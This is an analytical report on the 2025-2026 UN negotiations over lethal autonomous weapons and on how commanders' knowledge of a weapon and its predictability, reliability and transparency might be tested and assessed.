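The December text covers less of the information that commanders need than Article 36's list does. Under Part IV, states should ensure, through testing and training, that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do in its expected use. Article 36 also wanted commanders to have accurate information about the aim and setting of the attack. A well-trained crew could meet the recommendations in Part IV without knowing that a market opens in the area on Thursdays. They would still have to take the precautions that IHL requires, but the rolling text adds nothing to those. It also doesn't specify how much anyone must know, because its requirement that effects be "adequately" anticipated is effectively the same as Article 36's sufficiency test.

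The text addresses technology mainly through its effects. Part III prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, which are unpredictable in the sense that matters to a commander, though only "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". Reliability has no clause of its own. The text also addresses two dangers that Article 36 did not list, bias in the data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, though Article 36's button-pressing example illustrates the second.

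Accountability is the element of Article 36's list best covered in the UN text. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. Article 36's 2016 list did not include investigations. Part V also extends responsibility across the weapon's life cycle, as Article 36 wanted.

### Must a person make the legal assessment?

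Measure A refers to "assessment of legal obligations by a human", a phrase that reappears in the chair's June 2026 draft. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, sets out two readings of it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which discusses that draft. The phrase could mean that a person must answer for the assessment but need not carry out every part of it, or that no machine may carry out any part.

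Sari thinks only the first reading is tenable. A commander can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the weapon, once it is searching, can identify a particular object as a launcher. If the law required a person to take this step, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the states drafting separate rules for permitted weapons plainly did not believe that.

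Article 36 can accept part of this, since it requires only that the commander can judge beforehand that whatever the weapon strikes, in this place and period, will be a lawful target. The ICRC takes much the same approach. Sari replies that at launch there is no particular object to verify yet. This objection is strong when the area is large or full of things that resemble the target, but much weaker when the commander knows the area contains no such things. The clause leaves the question open, so governments on both sides could accept it.

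The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is vague, which was also the critics' objection to "meaningful". Sari reports that delegations repeatedly called it vague and said that each understood it differently. Sari nevertheless advised the group to leave the phrase undefined rather than adopt a poor definition. It seems to combine the British "context-appropriate human involvement" with the American "human judgment", and to include "control" for the other states.

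### Where did the clauses come from?

The best evidence suggests that the wording came from earlier UN texts. Part V repeats two phrases from the 2019 Guiding Principles almost exactly: accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and weapons should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's last session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tells delegates that one paragraph was in essence the language of the group's 2023 report with some clarification. He was probably referring to the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which the 2023 report had recommended.

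Article 36 had direct access to the drafters. Its *Target profiles* (2020) expanded a statement the organisation had made to the GGE in March 2019, and proposed building both the definition of these weapons and the rules for them around the target profile. The December text refers to "types of targets" and to target "parameters", but not to target profiles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also kept pressing for the older phrase, "meaningful human control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered that March, it told the group that meaningful accountability was possible only with meaningful human control.

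Article 36 and its allies had presented their concept to the GGE in person for years. But the text contains neither a citation nor their distinctive wording, and words such as "timely" are too common to show borrowing. Its similarity to Article 36's elements is therefore a parallel. Article 36 could plausibly have influenced the text, but nobody has documented how.

### The draft of September 2026

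Between December and June the chair's text gained a clause requiring a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This was much closer to Article 36's first element, on technology, than anything in the December version.

When the GGE met for its final session on 31 August, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or make it stronger. In the speech, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty asked them to preserve the new clause and the paragraph on human control. Docherty also asked the drafters to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", because some proposed revisions would have separated them.

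On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. The December text had covered this in a clause against making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he left the matter for later negotiations. He also changed a clause that had asked states to ensure "an understanding". Because understanding is hard to ensure, the clause now required only that something can be understood. If this was the clause on a weapon's capabilities and limits, as seems likely, the information element became weaker too, because a commander may be able to understand a weapon without ever having tried to.

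Most of the delegations that spoke that day were ready to accept the result. South Korea thought the group had reached its goal, and France and Canada could accept the text. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". The chair then sent the paragraphs on the role of humans to an informal meeting that evening.

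### What the final report lost

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September, after cuts made on the last day. The fullest account of the cuts comes from the *Washington Post*, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the summary in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked observers to leave. Human Rights Watch separately named the same two governments and listed further deletions. One of the *Post*'s sources, quoted in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), calls the process "a death of a thousand cuts". The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions, so their reasons for particular deletions are not on record.

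| Clause | December 2025 | Draft at the start of the last session | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed for compliance | Yes | Yes | Kept, probably reworded |
| Limits on targets, time, area and engagements | "Should" | Yes | Not among the reported cuts |
| No change of mission parameters without a human | "Should" | Yes | Still there on the last day |
| Deactivation or neutralisation | "Should" | Yes | Not among the reported cuts |
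| Predictable and reliable | No | Yes | Cut |
| Traceable and explainable | No | Yes | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Yes | Cut |
| Design and development | Yes | Yes | Cut |
| Legal standard | International law, in particular IHL | The same | IHL only |

The *Post* also reported the removal of a duty for humans to review AI-identified military targets before any attack. The December text does not explicitly include such a duty. The nearest clause is measure A, the legal assessment by a human, and the newspaper may have meant that measure's successor, read in the stricter of Sari's two ways. A literal duty to review each target would have been odd in this text, because a weapon hardly counts as autonomous if its operator reviews each target before it fires.

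Of the elements on Article 36's list, the deletions affected technology most. The report lost "predictable", "reliable" and "explainable", the nearest equivalent of Article 36's "transparent". None of those words was in the December text, so the loss relative to that text is smaller than the news reports suggest. The report is still clearly weaker than the December text on ethics, design and the range of law it refers to. The narrower range of law limits the report to armed conflict, so it does not cover a sentry gun that guards a palace in peacetime.

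The phrase about control also seems to have changed. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey referred on the last day to "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment", against Docherty's advice. Someone could argue from that wording that the machine or its software may have control as long as a human judges at some point. Turkey said for the record that it reads the phrase as setting no standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

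The *Post* noted that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive has provisions similar to those the American delegation removed. The most likely explanation is that the United States objected to an international commitment more than to the content. President Trump had also ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive, and the new version was still not out in late September. American negotiators may not have wanted to settle in Geneva what the Pentagon was rewriting. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch offered a broader reason, that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines wherever it wants to keep a technological lead.

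### Which weapons the report covers

The report also changed the description of the weapons. Sari quotes the new wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" finding and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, whereas the December version required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari warns that the looser wording might include a distant sensor merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether states would then have to review such sensors as weapons.

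Before the adoption, the chair recorded that the group understood a new phrase, "specific group of targets", to mean a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to strike, the weapon counts as autonomous. The formation example is close to Article 36's 2016 example of a group of vehicles in a bounded area, but Article 36 used its example to decide when one human judgement could cover several strikes. Under the UN text, a weapon sent against a known formation appears to fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon, so the control clauses would not apply to it.

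The UN text covers only lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it also leaves out systems that propose targets for a person to approve. Article 36 developed its standard partly for people in that position. Leaving them out omits half of the problem that made Article 36 ask for more than a human decision.

Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the day after the adoption that 128 countries had agreed. AFP's story, carried by Geo News as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but thought it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

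### For and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty mainly argued that it was urgent. In den Bosch warned in March that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited (Reuters, carried by bdnews24, 2026). The same story mentions AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran. In August the UN and the ICRC repeated their joint call for bans and restrictions, saying that "the risks have intensified" (Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026)). Campaigners objected to the recommendations themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asks for the text on reviews, testing and training to become part of a legally binding instrument.

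Russia and the United States replied that existing law was enough. Turkey made the most detailed case on that side. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want sentences containing "must" to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also wanted to protect research and industry, and to rule out any duty to share source code or training data. Turkey's worry about Additional Protocol I is serious for Article 36's approach, because the organisation derived its requirement for control over individual attacks from three articles of that treaty.

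The claim that existing law suffices is harder to accept as a general answer. Governments agree that IHL applies to these weapons, but not on whether it requires a person to make the legal assessment of each attack, or on what counts as an "attack" when a weapon searches for two days. A treaty might not resolve these questions either, but it would at least force governments to choose binding wording, which the September report did not do.

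### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

Several governments tried to start negotiations based on the report. Magnus Løvold covered the diplomacy for a newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that criticised the treaty's opponents. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol during 2027, building on the GGE's elements. Peru's ambassador then suggested a 2028 deadline, with fifteen days of talks each year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

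The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By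 half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia in the headline, but mentions only Russian objections in the account of the last hours. A Swissinfo story reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, supports an American role. It lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries wanted. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler also reproduces.

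The Swiss assessment has some merit, because the GGE's previous mandate was only to "consider and formulate" elements, and states have now agreed to start drafting an instrument. But they did not settle whether it will be binding or contain prohibitions. Because the instrument needs consensus, Russia or the United States can block any clause on control, including those kept in September.

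## Can a weapon be shown to be predictable, reliable and transparent?

The GGE's final report no longer mentions these three properties, so the 2016 definitions are still the ones to examine. Article 36 calls a technology predictable if it responds as people expect, reliable if it rarely fails and fails safely when it does, and transparent if its "practical users can understand how it works".

In its 2017 questions for weapon reviewers, Article 36 asks whether the parts of a system that identify, select and apply force to targets are sufficiently predictable, reliable and transparent. The evidence should include performance against the design specification, testing and technical validation, the instruction and training of operators, and openness about how the system classifies objects as targets. Under the category of information, Article 36 also asks how thoroughly testers have checked what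 else might match the target profile and what might interfere with the matching in different settings.

The questions focus the review on the seeker and its software rather than the engine and airframe, which armies already know how to test. But the answer to each question still depends on what "sufficiently" means.

### The machine and the place

Article 36 treated predictability as a property of the machine, but more fundamentally as a property of the machine and its surroundings together. If that is right, testing the machine alone in a laboratory cannot show whether the weapon is predictable.

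Some invented figures show how much the environment matters. Suppose a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank once in every 20 tractors it passes. Over a desert test range, where one flight in 1,000 meets a tractor, it will strike one about once in 20,000 flights. Over farmland at harvest time, where every flight passes two tractors, it will strike one on almost one flight in ten. Accurate desert tests would not predict how often the same munition strikes tractors over farmland.

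The example also suggests a division of work in which testers measure the error rate per tractor, which depends mostly on the machine, and the commander finds out how many tractors are in the area. The division isn't perfectly clean, because mud, low sun or camouflage netting can change the error rate too. Still, error rates for each kind of object are more useful to a reviewer than a single overall score, which doesn't show the mixture of scenes that produced it.

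In its model practices for testing military AI, the think tank CNAS (2024) asks for data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

### Predictable

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, and vice versa. A missile whose engine always cuts out below minus 30 degrees is unreliable in the cold but entirely predictable, so its users can wait for warmer weather. A seeker that picks the right vehicle 99 times in 100 is more reliable, but it is less predictable if nobody can say which kind of scene causes the error. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same contrast between mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, and AI, whose failures can depend on context and be hard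 to anticipate.

UNIDIR examined the subject in a 2020 study, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*. Its press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), criticised the "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable, and the lack of clarity about how to measure and enforce the right thresholds. The summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists standardised metrics for grading both properties among the study's recommendations. Four years after Article 36 published its definitions, then, UNIDIR thought that both the thresholds and a method of measurement were missing.

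Holland Michel was more pessimistic in his next study, on data problems. UNIDIR quotes him saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains why it matters whether a failure can be foreseen. If tests reveal that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

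"Unforeseeable" seems too strong for the simplest weapons. Anyone who knows that a shell detects targets by their hot engines can foresee that it may strike a lorry. The word better fits systems that engineers have trained on examples, where nobody has written down what the system responds to. Even with these systems, each failure that testers find and publish becomes predictable, so testing improves predictability whether or not engineers can fix the fault.

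Testers can directly measure some aspects of a weapon's predictability, reliability and transparency, though choosing which scenarios to test is harder. They can run the same scenario many times and record how widely the results vary. They can also ask trained operators to predict in writing what the weapon will do in a new scenario, then run it and score the predictions.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to identify the assumptions behind them about the system under test. It focuses on agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, an agentic AI system that scans intelligence and presents commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational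 evaluation and oversight".

Testers can never test every situation, so they usually sort possible situations into classes and sample from each. Richard and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a planning system that proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other reassigns the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" may sample only the harmless one.

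The authors inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents work and ran no experiments of their own. They excluded narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so their criticism does not apply to a sensor-fused shell, but it would apply to a weapon that planned its own search over several days. They conclude that the documented record cannot support broad claims about how such a system behaves. Once the methods mature, it could support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission, constraints that software enforces while the system runs, or how much results vary between runs.

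On this evidence, testers can show that a weapon is predictable only against stated objects, in stated conditions and for a stated time. Article 36's definition implies that no method could show that a weapon is predictable in general. States have not agreed how accurate the forecasts must be, and the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons depends on the same accuracy threshold.

### Reliable

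Reliability has the most mature method, which is to count failures. If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After *n* trials without a failure, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

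Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed.

| Failure rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

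Even a weapon that meets the standard can easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 uses, half the rate the 1-in-1,000 standard allows, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a weapon would need to fail only about once in 28,000 uses.

Testers can fly the seeker over a range and record what it would have struck, or use a simulator, instead of firing 3,000 live missiles. With a simulator, someone must show that the sensor responds to simulated tractors as it does to real ones, which again takes field trials.

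Someone must also define what counts as a failure. If hitting a tractor were the only failure counted, a munition that never fired would pass 3,000 trials, so wrong strikes and missed targets need separate counts.

The assumption that test runs are independent causes more trouble than the arithmetic. Suppose testers reach 3,000 runs by flying over the same 30 scenes a hundred times each, and the software gives the same answer whenever it sees the same scene. Because they have tested only 30 distinct scenes, a clean record shows only that the weapon fails in fewer than about one scene in ten. Agentic systems break the assumption in another way. Richard and colleagues point out that each step such a system takes affects the next, so a small early variation can change the whole run, and testers can underestimate their uncertainty.

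A clean record also applies only to the mixture of scenes in the test. The munition in the earlier example would probably pass 3,000 flights over the desert, since it strikes a tractor there only once in 20,000 flights. The army could then honestly certify that it hits a tractor on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, but the certificate would be useless over the harvest, where the munition would hit one on almost one flight in ten.

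A software update has a similar effect because it produces a different machine. The old trials count only to the extent that engineers can show the update did not change the tested behaviour. They may be able to show this for a few lines of navigation code, but probably not for a retrained target classifier, because retraining may alter its response to any scene. An army that retrained its classifier every month would therefore need 3,000 new trials a month to keep the claim.

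Systems with memory can also change without any update. Richard and colleagues describe software that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer its own past inferences along with the observations, without distinguishing between them. Over time the inferences alter its behaviour, but the version number stays the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. They suggest that test evidence should have an expiry condition and a named owner, and that the decision to keep a system in service should be ongoing. That is sensible, though an expiry condition only helps if someone will withdraw the weapon when it is met.

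Article 36 also defines a reliable weapon as one that fails safely, which can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the seeker picks a wrong target less than once in 100 uses, and a separate check stops at least nine in ten of those errors before the weapon fires. Wrong strikes then happen less than once in 1,000 uses. Testers need about 300 trials without an error to show the seeker's rate, and about 30 deliberately provoked errors, all caught, to show that the check works. That is roughly 330 trials instead of 3,000, though confidence in the combined result is slightly lower.

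How much testing this saves depends on how closely the provoked errors resemble real ones. Testers can jam a sensor, cut a data link or drive a tractor past, but they can only provoke failures they have thought of. If the check uses the same camera as the seeker, the same glare may make both fail.

The US Department of Defense has published several documents on how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD (2024), a manual in force since December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of such systems. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and a separate guidebook for autonomous systems followed in September 2025 (DoD, 2025).

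Of the three properties, reliability comes closest to being assessable. Reviewers can count failures and use a sound method to calculate a bound on the failure rate, and two reviewers with the same data would get the same bound. They could still disagree about whether the test scenes were the right ones, and states have not agreed on a standard for judging whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough.

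### Transparent

The phrase "understand how it works" can mean understanding a weapon's mechanism or knowing what the weapon will do next. Most drivers can predict very well how an automatic gearbox will behave, though they could not describe its mechanism. Prediction matters more for control over an attack, because knowing the structure of a neural network is of little use to a commander who cannot tell what the weapon will strike.

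*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, reports that international debates use "transparency" even more broadly, to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A reviewer who used the word this way and also assessed predictability and reliability separately would score those two properties twice.

Roff and Moyes proposed, more specifically, that users should be able to interrogate a system, get feedback on whether it was working within appropriate limits and, if a commander's goal changed, get assurance that it had switched to the new one. A reviewer could test the last of these by changing the goal partway through an exercise and asking the crew whether the weapon had switched.

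Computer scientists have a general method for the predictive reading, called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well people can predict a system's outputs given its explanations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted the same idea in its explainable AI programme to measure whether explanations work.

Recent results suggest that explanations make people feel they understand more than they do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, the language model GPT-4's answer to it, and an altered version of the question. The volunteers predicted the model's answer to the altered version, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but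 their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Explanations helped most when the altered question added background facts, raising accuracy from 76% to 82%. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, the volunteers were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because a plausible detail in the explanation misled them.

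Hong and Roth read their results more favourably, as a modest and uneven improvement. The conditions of their study were also very different from a battlefield. The questions were trivia, the model is several generations old, and a crew that trains with one weapon for months should predict it better than volunteers who have just started using a chatbot. The gap between confidence and accuracy is still worrying, and it appears elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people became more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when they saw explanations, even when the recommendations were wrong. A clear, well-designed display could similarly make a weapon's operator more willing to press the button by reflex.

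Reviewers could adapt the method to weapons. They would show trained operators a few hundred new scenes, ask whether the weapon would strike or hold its fire in each, and compare the answers with what it did. They should score operators on how often they foresee the strikes, above all the wrong ones, because raw accuracy can mislead. If the weapon held its fire in 95% of the scenes, an operator who always answered "hold" would score 95% without understanding the weapon. To measure how well operators foresee wrong strikes, the test needs plenty of scenes in which the weapon goes wrong.

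Such tests are slow, and researchers have begun to replace the human volunteers with language models. This would be a bad shortcut for weapon reviews. A language model may be able to predict the system without using the explanation, a weakness that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* identifies. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model gave the same yes/no prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time. A reviewer needs to know whether the weapon's own crew can predict it, which only testing that crew can show.

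Article 36's later paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes turning transparency into a legal requirement of "explicability", which would prohibit systems that function in certain ways and give weapon reviewers something definite to examine. Civilian law already imposes similar duties on automated data processing. A prohibition would be easier to apply than a sliding scale, since a reviewer could refuse any weapon whose makers cannot explain its choice of targets. But reviewers would be testing whether an explanation exists, and the experiments suggest that an explanation can convince people without helping them predict the system.

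A method for assessing transparency therefore exists, but it is borrowed, and weapon reviewers would have to adapt it. Transparency is less settled than reliability, because the choice between the two readings of "understand" remains open. States have also not agreed what share of a weapon's strikes its crew must be able to foresee.

### Who would set the pass mark?

Most of the missing pieces are decisions that experiments cannot make. Testing can show that a munition hits the wrong object less than once in 1,000 uses, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the object is likely to be and the purpose of the attack. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* discusses this question in terms of "trustworthiness". If trustworthiness were absolute, no state could buy a system that fell short of it. The author expects states to treat it as a matter of degree, tied to the system's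 function and the consequences of a mistake. National policy would then have to specify the level for each class of system, and states would apply it in weapon reviews. States, or groups of states, might prescribe thresholds for different uses.

It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each use, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a munition that searches for vehicles among farms should not have to meet the same one. It is just as important to set the threshold before testing begins. Richard and colleagues distinguish the people who test and evaluate a system from the authority that decides whether to field it, which also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. Without a threshold set in advance, that authority can decide during a war that a disappointing result is good enough.

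States have agreed on figures of this kind before under the same convention. The technical annex to the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days. The United States and Russia, the two governments that led the cuts in September 2026, are both parties to that protocol.

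So a rule adopted by consensus can include a number. The annex sets a pass mark for mines but doesn't prescribe a test, and no such mark exists for autonomous weapons, although they are tested. The mine figure was easier to write because a self-destruct timer works in much the same way in a field or a forest, apart from the effects of cold and damp. A seeker's record depends on its surroundings, such as the number of tractors nearby. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons would have to state the test conditions along with the number, including the objects that testers must put in front of the sensor.

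## How much must a commander know before an attack?

Someone who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses a place and a moment, and mainly needs to know what will be there when the shell lands. With a weapon that finds its own targets, the user chooses a kind of object, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it strikes. Article 36 described this in 2019 as applying force to a "what" instead of a "where and when". The user therefore has to know about every place the weapon might strike and everything there that might trigger it. Good test results can't provide all of this knowledge, because testers don't know where the commander will use the weapon.

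### The outcome, the technology and the context

In its 2016 key elements, Article 36 asked for accurate information on three subjects:

- *the outcome sought*: the commander's objective, and the consequences the commander wants to avoid;
- *the technology*: which types of object the weapon will treat as targets, whether or not the commander wants to hit them, and how it applies force;
- *the context of use*: the surroundings in which the weapon will operate, including any civilians and civilian objects.

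Different people and systems may collect the information, but Article 36 wrote that it must be brought together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. Article 36 did not ask for certainty, since commanders already accept some doubt about what their weapons will do.

Commanders ought to know what outcome they want from an attack. IHL requires them to direct it at a "specific military objective", but SIPRI (2023) reports a dispute about how specific the objective must be when a weapon works from target profiles. Some argue that a class of targets is enough. On that view, "any tank in this valley" could count as an objective even if the commander had little idea whether the valley contained a tank.

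In 2017 Article 36 gave weapon reviewers questions to ask about the technology and the context. It said they should ask which military objects fit the target profile, and which other objects and people also fit it. They should ask whether users can limit the weapon's area and time of operation enough for a commander to judge the strikes that may follow, and whether circumstances could change so that a strike becomes pointless, undesirable or illegal. They should also ask whether people understand the weapon's physical effects well enough, given that nobody knows exactly where it will strike.

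Physical effects matter even if the weapon never picks a wrong target. As an illustration, if 200 civilians were spread evenly over each square kilometre, a warhead that harms everyone within 50 metres would harm an average of 1.6 civilians with each strike on a tank there. One that harms people only within five metres would harm a civilian about once in 64 strikes. Article 36 drew the same contrast in 2016 between a heavy explosive and an explosively formed projectile, a slug of metal that applies its force narrowly.

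### The sensor-fused shell

The sensor-fused shells in Article 36's example, which strike the first match in a search area, are GIWS's SMArt 155 and BAE Systems' BONUS. Their users know the size of the search area, and the search ends when the shell detonates or neutralises itself, so they are fairly well informed about area and time. They may not know whether the area also contains something else that would match, such as a tractor, a lorry or a school bus.

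Article 36 said these matches could happen but cited no tests of either shell. In 2014 it complained that nobody had published which civilian objects might match, and said this made it hard to believe that states were fully implementing existing law.

The complaint shows less than Article 36 wanted it to, because an army can know something without publishing it. It might give its gunners a thorough list but keep it secret, since an enemy could use the list to choose decoys. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the army has a thorough list or none. A reviewer inside the defence ministry can ask whether the list exists and whether the gunners have it, and should get a yes or a no.

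In 2019 Article 36 illustrated the problem with two overlapping circles, one for the things the commander intends to hit and one for the things that match the weapon's target profile. A typical anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg. The higher threshold spares most people who walk over the mine, but weight cannot distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's. Designers can narrow a profile to reduce civilian matches, but the weapon may then miss real targets whose signal is slightly unusual.

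Article 36 expected commanders to know what a weapon would target, but not its sensor's exact settings. Commanders depend on testers to find out what it targets. Testers who tried a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles would be guessing if they told commanders that it targets nothing else. Article 36 thought it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to explain the destruction of civilian vehicles by not having known that the weapon could target them.

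Machine learning makes it harder to list the civilian objects that could match a weapon's target profile. Objects that wrongly match a learned profile may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice, so testers can list only the errors they happen to have found. In a November 2019 outline for regulation, Moyes (2019) proposed prohibiting systems that machine learning makes so complex that commanders cannot know what the target profiles respond to.

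Designers could also add profiles of things the weapon should not attack, such as the markings on an ambulance. Article 36 was wary of this because IHL presumes that objects are civilian without evidence to the contrary, whereas a list of protected shapes protects only what is on it. It suggested a rule that commanders must not rely on such features when they estimate civilian harm. The rule would make them overestimate the harm from a weapon whose safeguards work well, but that is the better error, because without the rule an army could use the safeguards to justify searching a larger area.

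### Does more area and time always mean less control?

Article 36 claimed in 2016 that, in environments of equal complexity, "greater area and greater time of operation necessarily mean reduced control". It reasoned that a commander understands a larger area less well, that people and objects come and go, and that the commander's intentions may change after launch.

A simple model can test the part of the claim that concerns people and objects. Let *A* be the search area in square kilometres and *T* the time in minutes during which the weapon can strike. Let *d* be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, *r* the number that arrive per square kilometre per minute, and *m* the chance that a civilian vehicle matches the target profile. Then:

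expected civilian matches = *m*(*dA* + *rAT*)

The term *dA* counts the vehicles already there, and *rAT* counts those that arrive. "Equal complexity" now means having the same *m*, *d* and *r*.

The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any weapon. On land, *m* is 0.1, *d* is 2 and *r* is 0.02. At sea, where the vehicles are ships, *m* is still 0.1, but *d* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.0001. The last column also assumes that vehicles arrive and match independently of one another.

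| Search | Vehicles at the start | Arrivals | Expected civilian matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, 1 km², 5 minutes | 2 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Land, 1 km², 120 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Land, 25 km², 5 minutes | 50 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 99% |
| Land, 25 km², 120 minutes | 50 | 60 | 11 | Over 99.9% |
| Sea, 100 km², 120 minutes | 1 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 20% |

The two-hour search of 100 km² of sea has about the same result as the five-minute search of 1 km² of land. This supports Article 36's caveat that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. A single maximum area for every environment would therefore be too strict at sea or too loose on land.

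Making the search area 25 times larger produces 25 times as many matches, but making the search 24 times longer only about doubles them. In a short search, most matches come from vehicles that are already there, and new arrivals outnumber those only after 100 minutes. The model probably understates the effect of time, because it gives each vehicle only one chance to match. A sensor that observes the same tractor for two hours views it from many angles, so it has more chances to mistake it for a tank.

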